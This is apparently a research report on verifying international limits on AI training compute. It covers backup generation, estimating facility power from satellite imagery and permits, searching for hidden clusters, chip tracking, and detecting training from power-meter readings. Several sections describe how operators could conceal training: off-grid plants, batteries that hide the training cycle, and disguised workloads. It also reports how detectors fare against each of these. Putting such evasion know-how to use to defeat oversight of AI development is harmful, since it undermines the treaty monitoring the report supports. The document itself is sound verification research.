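In 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) repeatedly authorised grid operators to call on data centres' backup power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. That section lets the energy secretary order power generation in an emergency. The year's first order, on 24 January, covered Texas. By mid-November, DOE (2026) listed 13 orders authorising grid operators to direct backup generation, not counting extensions. Seven were for PJM, three for Duke, two for the Southwest Power Pool in the central United States, and one for Texas.

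DOE's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) was issued on 18 May during a heatwave, when PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW in reserve at that day's peak. It let PJM direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators or batteries, but only as a last resort before or during the highest level of grid emergency, when blackouts are imminent or under way. The order exempted hospitals, emergency services, water plants and similar facilities. PJM had a day to send DOE a list of every backup source it used.

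EPA treats operation under these orders as emergency use, so the hours do not count towards the 50-hour allowance. PJM's seven orders and their extensions were in force for more than five weeks in total, or roughly 900 hours. DOE's list shows when PJM had the authority but not whether PJM used it, so actual use could have been much lower or even zero.

Under such an order, a cluster with full backup would switch to its backup power and could keep computing while its grid power went to other customers. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of PJM's region, says PJM received authority in early July to have transmission owners curtail supply to large customers with backup generation. A site like Fairwater Atlanta, which has no generators for its GPUs, could not switch them to backup power.

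### When backup becomes the regular supply

Backup generators can also become a regular source of power without an emergency order. Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026), in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use*, warn that this could increase pollution and noise near data centres. They work for Inlyte Energy, a battery company that would benefit if data centres chose batteries instead. Records of how long diesel generators run would be better evidence, but the EPA's published dataset of owners' reports covers 2015, before the growth of large AI clusters.

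Temporary gas turbines can stay in place long after a cluster starts up. At Southaven, SpaceX has until July 2027 to remove the last of the temporary turbines that supply Colossus 2, 21 months after the first cluster there started up. According to the law firm Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”*, new federal rules set a looser nitrogen oxide limit for temporary turbines than for permanent ones.

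Some developers now start with gas generators that can run continuously. If the turbines at Stargate Abilene became backup once the campus had its full grid connection, the campus could return to them during a grid outage. A pipeline would still supply their gas, so they would not be limited to the day or two of fuel that a tank holds. An inventory that lists them as "backup" would understate how long they can power the cluster.

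### Consequences for a verifier

A fall in grid consumption is weak evidence that a cluster has stopped, because an operator could run the site on its own generators while the utility's meter shows almost no demand. To confirm a shutdown, a verifier would have to measure the output of the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection, or measure the power that reaches the chips. Deliberately cutting the grid supply may also have no effect on a fully protected cluster until its fuel runs out.

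Generator capacity gives only a rough idea of the load an operator wants to protect. If an outsider counts 100 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, their total capacity is 250 MW. With spare capacity of 14 to 54%, as in the earlier examples of gas plants, the protected load would be 162 to 219 MW. At Fairwater Atlanta, this method could miss almost all of the computing.

Regional totals of generator capacity can overstate the load that data centres actually draw. The COMPASS paper puts US data centres' electricity use at 233 TWh a year as of 2024, an average load of 26.6 GW. Sierra Club's count gives Northern Virginia alone about the same capacity in diesel generators. Growth since 2024 explains some of this, but spare units and sites that run below their maximum load probably explain more. The count is also hard to reconcile with DOE's estimate of more than 35 GW of unused backup nationwide,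 which T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reported in October 2026. The two figures may use different definitions of available capacity.

Fuel and testing records can narrow these uncertainties. Operators test their generators regularly, and a log of each engine's running hours lets a verifier distinguish short tests from sustained use. The verifier can also use fuel deliveries to estimate how much energy the generators produced, after allowing for changes in the amount of fuel stored. If a 100 MW site can store two days' fuel, its stock could change by up to 336,000 gallons without the verifier knowing. That is 29% of a week's consumption at full load but 7% of a month's, so delivery records are more useful for detecting a long training run than a short one.

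Most of these records belong to the operator, its fuel supplier or a domestic regulator. A foreign verifier would need access to them and a way to check that the operator had declared every tank and supplier.

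## Finding and sizing a facility from outside

Public documents and satellite images can give an outsider a fairly good idea of a known facility's size, even without the operator's fuel or testing records. This is possible because the operator has to apply for permits, buy generators and usually install cooling equipment outdoors. Finding an undeclared facility is harder because the search has to start without an address.

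### What each kind of evidence measures

Most of the evidence in the table concerns plans or capacity. Thermal images are the exception, because they can show whether equipment is running.

| Evidence | What it measures | Conversion to megawatts | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility and grid filings | Power that a customer has requested or contracted | Already in megawatts | Many requested projects never open |
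| Air permits | Number and type of generators | Units × rating | Spare units and abandoned plans |
| Construction permits | Owner, dates and floor area | Area × assumed power per square metre | Power per square metre varies widely |
| Equipment orders | Generators bought | Units × rating | The buyer may not have chosen a site |
| Pipeline connections | Most gas the site can receive | Gas flow × energy content × efficiency | Unknown efficiency and unused pipeline capacity |
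| Images of cooling units | Most heat the site can remove | Cooling capacity ÷ overhead | Mistaking one type of cooling for another |
| Images of generators | Units installed so far | Units × typical rating | Spare or idle units |
| Thermal images | Surface temperature | No reliable direct conversion | Weather, and heat that leaves as warm air or vapour |

Generators are the easiest equipment to convert into an estimate of a site's power use. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Sterling, Virginia, on eight gas turbines since September 2025, and Cleanview reports that they provide all its power. Thomas puts the plant at 132 MW, or 16.5 MW per turbine. With no grid connection, the site cannot draw more than 132 MW for long, and if one turbine is a spare, the site's load is at most about 116 MW.

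An air permit often lists the turbine models before they arrive, but it may not cover everything on the site. Thomas found no permits for batteries at Meta's two gas plants in New Albany, Ohio, although satellite images showed what appeared to be storage containers beside the generators. Images also show how far construction has progressed. At another New Albany campus, 18 of the 32 engines planned for the first phase were visible in May 2026, about 70 MW of the planned 120 to 126 MW.

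Floor area is a much weaker guide. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* shows from city permits that Meta began building five tents for AI chips in New Albany between April and June 2026. Each is about 125,000 square feet, which makes about 58,000 square metres in total. A 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, has an announced footprint of 100,000 square metres, or 1 kW per square metre, while a compact 10 MW facility can fit in about 2,000 square metres, or 5 kW per square metre. At those densities, the tents could need from 58 to 290 MW.

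An equipment order may not show where the equipment will go. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova with a total capacity of nearly 1 GW. Thomas's forecast for 2027 includes 840 MW of additional Crusoe turbines at "Stargate Abilene or other sites". Adding the whole order to Abilene's total could overstate its power, and adding it to several sites would count the same turbines more than once.

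The amount of power a gas pipeline can support depends on the efficiency of the plant it supplies. A million cubic feet of gas a day can support about 4.4 MW at 35% efficiency and 7 MW at 55%, which a combined-cycle plant can reach. The pipeline's capacity sets only an upper limit on the site's power, because the site may take less gas than the pipeline can deliver.

Thermal images are useful mainly for showing when a new site's cooling starts. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* describes images with 3.5 m resolution that reveal this, often days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu sells these images, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. At that resolution, a cooling fan 5.5 m across covers only about two pixels. Clouds also block thermal images, and the temperature of a roof or fan does not show how much heat the moving air carries away.

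### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat. The cooling system has to remove that heat, so its capacity is related to the site's maximum load. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in a satellite image, counts the units and their fans, and measures the size of the fans or the floor space of each unit. It then estimates the capacity of each unit with a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The rest of the calculation is:

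IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the equipment lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

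144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. If the cooling overhead is 1.1 (an illustrative value), the building can support 191 MW of IT load. With a PUE of 1.2, its total power would be 230 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates an IT capacity of 237 MW for the whole site.

The close match at Omaha supports estimating cooling capacity from fans, but it does not show that actual load can be estimated from cooling capacity. The permit also gives a rated capacity, and the building may run well below it.

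Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI's usual margin is more cautious, at a factor of 1.4, and covers 80% of its estimates. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means 71 to 140 MW.

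The largest known mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The method does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, because they can house tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

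Combining several kinds of evidence reduces the risk of such mistakes. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building at Stargate Abilene, from sources including substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and direct reports of capacity. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany combines tents, rented data centres and Meta's own buildings. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI used land-use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate the site at 691 MW.

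The method also works in countries that publish less about their data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling model and company disclosures to estimate the Inner Mongolia site's power at 170 MW and project that it will be 351 MW in early 2028. However, Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which hides one of the features analysts use to recognise a data centre.

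### Checking company claims against images

Satellite images are especially useful for following construction. Khazna Data Centers announced the Ajman project in October 2024 and planned to open it by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days before that statement. The steelwork did not appear to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also moved the completion date of the first phase to December 2026.

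Images of power equipment can also reveal capacity that the operator's permits do not cover. The Federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at the first Colossus, while aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. A satellite image from October showed 12. These images show how many turbines were present but cannot establish how many hours they ran.

The same study inferred the capacity of a substation at Colossus from its size. The substation looked about as large as a planned one for which the local utility had published a figure of 150 MW, so its capacity was probably also about 150 MW. This matched the additional power that the utility planned to deliver. The utility had already announced this plan, so the comparison was a consistency check rather than a prediction.

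The AI computing researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim argued in 2024 that satellite images could reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation accepts that images cannot show chips inside a building, but considers them good enough for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support the Federation's view for sites with visible cooling equipment. Its estimates for the first Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected capacity of 300 MW. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the site from a 50 MW data centre, but too wide to check compliance with a 300 MW limit.

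### How Cleanview traced a 7.5 GW plant to Amazon

AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how Cleanview identified Amazon in August 2026 as the customer of a planned 7.5 GW gas plant in Texas. Records for the plant's air permits, issued in January, listed a site. Amazon received construction permits in early August, and satellite images showed that workers had started clearing land at that site. Cleanview then asked Amazon, which confirmed the link.

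No single piece of evidence was enough. The air permits established the plant's size and location, the construction permits pointed to Amazon, and the images showed that work had begun. Without Amazon's confirmation, the connection would have remained a strong inference.

The 7.5 GW is the capacity of the generators the developer plans to install. With spare capacity of 14 to 54%, the range in the earlier examples, the data centres would need 4.9 to 6.6 GW. In August workers were still clearing the land, so the plant was producing nothing. A verifier can therefore learn about a large facility from its permit years before it opens, but the permitted capacity is a very poor estimate of the facility's current load.

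The case is also a weak test of whether outsiders could find a secret facility. The companies had applied for permits in a country where many permit records are public, and Amazon answered Cleanview's question. An operator trying to hide a cluster would not provide that help.

### How on-site generation changes what is visible

A site that generates its own electricity leaves fewer records with a utility, and an off-grid site may leave none. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, describes off-grid power as a relatively simple way to defeat electricity monitoring at any scale. It adds that off-grid power may attract less suspicion as governments encourage data centres to supply their own electricity.

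But the plant adds other evidence. It needs generators, exhaust stacks and a continuous supply of fuel, and in the United States it normally needs an air permit. It can also be loud. Residents a few hundred feet from the Vantage turbines in Virginia compare the noise to jet engines.

The plant also releases heat. At 35% efficiency, it needs 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.86 GW of fuel energy to produce 1 GW of electricity, and the remaining 1.9 GW or so becomes heat. The data centre then turns the 1 GW of electricity into heat as well, so together they release almost three times as much heat as a data centre of the same size powered by a distant plant.

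Local rules affect how much of this evidence reaches the public. According to Thomas, a 2025 Ohio law created a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants, with no public notice or hearing. A verifier relying on documents would learn less about such a plant than about one approved through a longer public process, although the generators would be just as visible from above.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that states could look for hidden clusters by monitoring both power grids and off-grid generation. However, it notes that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW and that some naval reactors can produce about that much electricity, so a state might be able to generate the power covertly. The 130 MW figure covers only the servers. The earlier estimates, which include network switches, cooling and electrical losses,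 give 174 to 203 MW, and some of those reactors might not be able to supply that much alone.

An off-grid site may later connect to the grid. Meta's plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, is designed to run without the grid, but it sits within a few hundred feet of a large substation. Meta has also told local officials that it will pay for new substations and power lines. Thomas takes this as a sign that the company will eventually connect the site. The utility's records would then cover at least part of its load.

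### Searching for an undeclared facility

Researchers sizing a known facility already have its location, but to find an unknown one they have to pick it out from all the other buildings in a region. Epoch AI usually begins with news reports, company announcements or existing databases. After reading that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers could limit their search to satellite images of that county. They found a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.

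The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres without such leads. A data hall can look like a warehouse, and a nearby substation may serve another customer. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Covering Texas once would cost about $10 million at the lowest price, plus the cost of examining the images. A government could afford this but would have to repeat the search often to notice new construction.

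Public databases give some idea of how much ordinary searching misses. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI now estimates that its database covers 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. It concentrates on large, recent data centres, so many smaller ones may be missing because nobody has looked for them, not because they are hidden. The 46% figure therefore cannot be used as the probability of finding a secret site.

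#### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for detecting a facility in satellite images at about 10 MW, which they treat as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size usually has large cooling towers or chillers that would be unusual on a small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole facility can fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

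The table shows their assessments and how long each facility would take to reach three limits on training compute. The times are for 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, as in the earlier example. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed international agreements. One would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ (also the EU's threshold), and two above 10²⁷.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Detection if nobody hides the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
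|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly possible | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | No distinctive outward signs | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Satellite images could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site small enough to escape notice would take years to reach it. They would be of little use for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a container of chips could reach in under a year.

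These assessments are not probabilities. The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin and comes from a 2025 experiment in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in images. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so this classifier's limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres.

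False alarms matter because there are so many buildings to check. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A tower on a small building is therefore a useful clue, but a search of a million small buildings would still find 30,000 with towers. Looking only for large cooling arrays on the ground would shorten the list, since most small buildings with a tower have something smaller.

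A site just too small to notice can also do more computing as chips become more efficient. With a PUE of 1.2, a 10 MW facility could hold about 4,000 H100-equivalents using the hardware at Horinger and about 9,800 using the hardware at Colossus 2.

#### What electricity records add

Utility records are another way to find data centres. Data centres tend to draw large amounts of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A verifier with billing data could look for steady loads above a certain size and compare them with a list of known facilities.

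Many electricity customers besides AI clusters have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, a range that probably leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. A 100 kW load is similar to that of many ordinary businesses with refrigeration or telephone equipment. Distinguishing AI training from other steady loads would require closer measurements at the site.

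Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 20 MW all night deserves a closer look, as does a building with large chillers but very little electricity billed to it. However, utilities have to share their data, and a foreign verifier cannot compel them to.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellite surveillance, and five include monitoring power consumption. Some combine these methods with people on the ground. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images to choose suspect sites for inspection. It also suggests collecting information from the companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a permanent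 system to track key parts of the AI supply chain and flag preparations for large training runs.

Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they expect the upper end of that range to be hard to hide.

### The precedent of cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a rough test of whether a government can find prohibited computing from the electricity it uses. Mining computers usually run day and night, as AI chips do, and the Chinese state controls the power grid. Many large mines closed or moved abroad after the ban, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China still hosted about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2022.

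This suggests that even a government that controls the grid may not find every prohibited load. However, the estimate relies on miners' internet addresses, which they can disguise. Some mines may also have survived because local officials tolerated them, which would be a failure of enforcement rather than detection.

The comparison with AI has other weaknesses. Mining computers can work almost independently, so a miner can split a large operation among many small buildings with ordinary internet connections. A frontier training run normally needs thousands of chips on a very fast network, which makes it easier to find. This difference would shrink if developers learned to spread training over distant sites without losing much efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume. Advanced AI chips are also more expensive than mining computers and come from fewer suppliers, so they are harder to buy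 unnoticed.

A hidden AI cluster could in one respect be harder to find than the private cryptocurrency miners that the Chinese government looked for on its own territory. Under an international agreement, the host government might be the one hiding the cluster, and it could withhold or alter the utility records that a foreign verifier needed.

Legal cryptocurrency mines would also complicate the search. US officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The sites average 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. A search for large, steady loads would flag many of these mines as possible AI clusters.

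### Tracking chips instead of searching for sites

An alternative is to record chips at the factory and follow them to their destination. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this more robust than searching for sites, because nearly every advanced AI chip passes through the same few points in the supply chain. Besides TSMC, the industry depends on three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need and on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies' factories could count chips before anyone could hide them.

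Tracking chips would also depend less on facility size. A site with 100 chips has almost no visible signature, but each chip could still have a serial number and a registered owner. Small thefts during transport would remain a risk and would matter more under an agreement with a low compute limit. A secret chip factory is a more distant concern because factories that can make these chips are extremely large and complex.

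The main gap is chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to their owners. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China with no known owner, and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know a chip's owner may still not know where the chip is.

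*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require existing chips to be gathered in monitored facilities. They think this is feasible for most AI chips, but harder the fewer chips an owner may keep outside these facilities. They consider secret projects with undeclared chips a significant challenge, and would add intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections.

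Chip tracking therefore reduces the need to search for sites but does not eliminate it. If tracking covered every new chip, a verifier would only have to search for clusters built from older ones. Searching is best suited to large sites, while tracking can also cover chips spread across small ones. A million missing H100s in one place would need 1.7 to 2 GW of capacity, more than any operating site in Epoch AI's ranking, and would be very difficult to hide. If they were split among a thousand sites, each site would need about 2 MW, which is too small for satellite images to detect reliably, but the owner would have to train across all thousand sites to use every chip on one model.

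## What a power meter reveals about the computing

A verifier that has found a site and counted its chips may still not know what the chips are doing. A power meter could help show what kind of work is running and how much. A verifier enforcing a ban on all training at a site mainly needs to know the kind of work, but one enforcing a limit such as 10²⁵ FLOP also needs to know the amount, because the site may be allowed to train smaller models.

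In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since tested several detectors, in simulations and on individual chips, and have had much more success recognising training than measuring how much computation took place.

### Following the cycle from the site's supply

A simple detector could look for the iteration cycle of training, which repeats about once a second, at one fixed frequency, but that frequency drifts during a run. Kimpson and colleagues follow it as it moves, using a method from passive sonar that physicists also use to search for gravitational waves. Their detector processes five minutes of meter readings in four steps:

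1. It divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It divides the strength at each frequency by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result is the frequency's contrast.
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains points for contrast and loses one point for every step it moves up or down the list of frequencies.

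The final score is an average over the frames:

score = (total contrast − total frequency steps) ÷ 36

Suppose a training cycle is 20 times as strong as the median, so its contrast is ln 20, or about 3. If the cycle moves up one frequency step in the next frame, a path that follows it gains 3 points for contrast and loses 1 for the step, for a net gain of 2. A path that stays at the old frequency gains about zero, so the best path follows the cycle. During inference, the strongest frequency jumps around at random, so any path either loses points for large jumps or passes through frequencies with little contrast.

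The detector reports training when the score is above a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set to give a false alarm in 1% of simulated recordings where inference replaced the main training run. At that setting, the detector found every training run with a typical drift of up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% of runs with the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second. A test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs without drift but only 23% of those with a drift of 0.4 cycles per second.

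These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part uses Ko and Zhu's model, which has some support from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model for the inference part, based on how serving systems schedule work, and have not checked it against real power readings. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, which should make detection harder. Operators keep measurements from whole facilities confidential, so outsiders cannot easily test either part.

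The main training run also accounted for 90% of the peak AI load in these tests. The example run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 2.6% of Colossus 2's chips over 100 days. In some tests the main run's share was as low as 20%, but the rest was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which also have cycles. In another, the detectors found a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. None of these tests shows whether a meter on the whole site could detect a run that used 2.6% of the load while the rest went to ordinary inference.

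### What the meter has to record

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The earlier example of a cluster that alternates between 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds shows why. A one-second average always covers a whole cycle, so every reading is 91 MW and the swing doesn't show. A half-second average falls to 82 MW when it includes the entire low-power phase and rises to 100 MW when it includes none of it.

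In the simulations, detection fell from 94% with half-second averages to 32% with one-second averages. It also fell to 33% when the meter took only one reading a second.

Two readings a second are enough only because, at that rate, a cycle faster than once a second appears in the readings as a slower one, which the detector can still follow. Some meters filter out fast variations to prevent this, and they would need to take about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the detector's range.

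A meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 readings a day, which is easy to store and send. Hourly billing data cannot show the cycle, so a verifier would probably need to install its own tamper-evident meter.

### When the operator hides the training

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of concealing a training run, at 46 settings in total. The detector still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. The most effective method they found, a variation on one of the eight, hid the training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

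Frontier training runs last for weeks, so a verifier has many chances to detect one. However, it cannot treat every high score as a violation. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no prohibited training. The verifier therefore has to combine evidence from many periods.

To do this, Kimpson and colleagues compare each score with 5,000 simulated recordings without the main training run. They calculate p, roughly the share of those recordings with a score at least as high, and convert it into a measure of evidence:

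evidence = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The test multiplies the evidence from successive periods and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A period with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while an unremarkable period with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. A score higher than all 5,000 comparisons multiplies it by about 35. Two such scores in a row give a product of about 1,250, so the earliest possible alarm comes after ten minutes.

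If the periods are statistically independent, this method keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the main training run, it raised three false alarms (0.15%), which is consistent with that limit.

Against the strongest concealment, the method caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would probably not catch many more, because for 25 of the 26 runs it missed, the combined evidence was not growing on average. Detection depended on the frequency of each run's cycle, and the baseline for that frequency stayed the same all day. Some of the hardest runs scored above the threshold in 2% of periods or fewer, close to the 1% expected without training.

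In a small experiment on one chip, concealment meant that a language model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Adjusting the training settings reduced the increase to 81%. If the 93% figure held at a larger scale, the example run would take 193 days instead of 100, or need nearly twice as many chips.

A trillion-parameter model would be about 33,000 times larger than the one in the experiment, so the actual overhead could be very different. A second method of concealment had a measured overhead of 267%, while a theoretical estimate ranged from 53% to 184% depending on the training task. The detector caught every run that used this method within six hours. A government that badly wanted a model might accept concealment even if it doubled the resources needed for training, especially if it already had the chips.

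### Other work with a similar rhythm

The detector recognises a repeating pattern in the power supply, which work other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested three detectors more elaborate than this one on five simulated loads that did not train a model. These included non-AI calculations with a similar cycle, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a power controller that switched on and off. Each detector had a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary inference but flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each load.

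The 1% rate therefore applies only if a site's permitted work resembles the inference in the simulation. Permitted work can be much more regular. For example, some operators use separate servers just to read users' prompts, and others run a model through large batches of test questions. A site doing such work could trigger alarms nearly all the time.

Chips can also add a regular variation of their own to the power draw. On the A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100, the power-management system makes the draw rise and fall about 0.3 to 0.45 times per second when the load is changing. This should matter less at a large site, because the chips' controllers are not synchronized and most of their variation cancels out.

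A verifier could record the known cycles in a site's power draw during a period without training and investigate any new ones. It would still have trouble where the rules allow some training, because the detector would find permitted fine-tuning as well as prohibited runs, and the frequency of a cycle does not show how large the job is.

### Batteries and the position of the meter

Batteries that smooth the load for the generators or the grid also hide the cycle from a meter on the supply side. In the earlier example, a meter between the battery and the generators would read a constant 91 MW.

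Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate such batteries, so the 96% and 87% figures do not apply to a site that smooths its load this way. This is a serious limitation because many large sites have other reasons to install batteries. A site could therefore hide its training cycle from the verifier unintentionally, and having a battery would not be suspicious. An operator that wanted to hide a run would need equipment able to handle the full swing in power and would lose some energy in every cycle, but its training would be no slower.

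The verifier can respond by placing its meter between the battery and the chips, where the power still alternates between 100 and 70 MW. It could also meter the battery, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training to keep the supply steady, and its power flow shows the cycle.

A meter between the batteries and the chips also measures power from backup generators, which a utility's meter would miss. But if the batteries are inside the server racks, the verifier needs meters inside the racks too. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 GPUs, or roughly 1,530 racks of 72. Metering only some of the racks would cost less, but the operator could run hidden training on the others.

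Other equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. In the simulations, halving the variation around one frequency reduced detection by no more than two percentage points, but removing at least 90% of the variation near the middle of the detector's range reduced detection to between 45% and 63%. A verifier would therefore have to test the electrical path at each site before relying on the meter there.

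### Measurements on single chips

Experiments on single chips provide real measurements, but they do not directly test the facility simulation, because a single chip has no other chips to wait for and so has no communication phase. On one A100 that drew about 370 watts, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%, compared with about 30% in the model of a whole cluster. Detectors for single chips therefore have to use finer patterns in the power draw.

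In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, at about 10 million readings a second. Their classifier first distinguishes AI from non-AI work, then training from inference.

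The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen, while always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The most distinctive part of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters. The speed of the chip's memory limits this step, and power dips briefly during it. Accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 readings a second, so a much slower probe might be enough.

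Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised with four strategies. They tested the classifier on each strategy after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the strategies, but only 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. Across the models for which they report slowdowns, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

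The "inference" in these recordings was only prompt reading, not text generation, so the 97% figure covers only part of what a chatbot does. The classifier may also fail on a different setup. In later tests on another set of H200 recordings, the version built with examples of disguised training flagged all permitted prompt reading as training. The version built without them flagged only 2.4% of it but missed one hidden training run entirely.

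An alternative is to use the sensors already inside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. On a type of GPU left out of its training data, its accuracy on ordinary workloads remained above 99%.

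Five rounds of tests with disguised workloads gave weaker results. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguises, which Rahman and Tajdari designed with access to an earlier version of the classifier. For training spread over several GPUs, the detection rate was at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for frontier training, but the largest setup had only eight GPUs.

Even a false-alarm rate of 3% would be a problem at a large site. Applied separately to 100,000 chips doing permitted work, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. The verifier would therefore have to combine results from many chips, and the errors might not cancel out if all the chips were running the same unusual workload.

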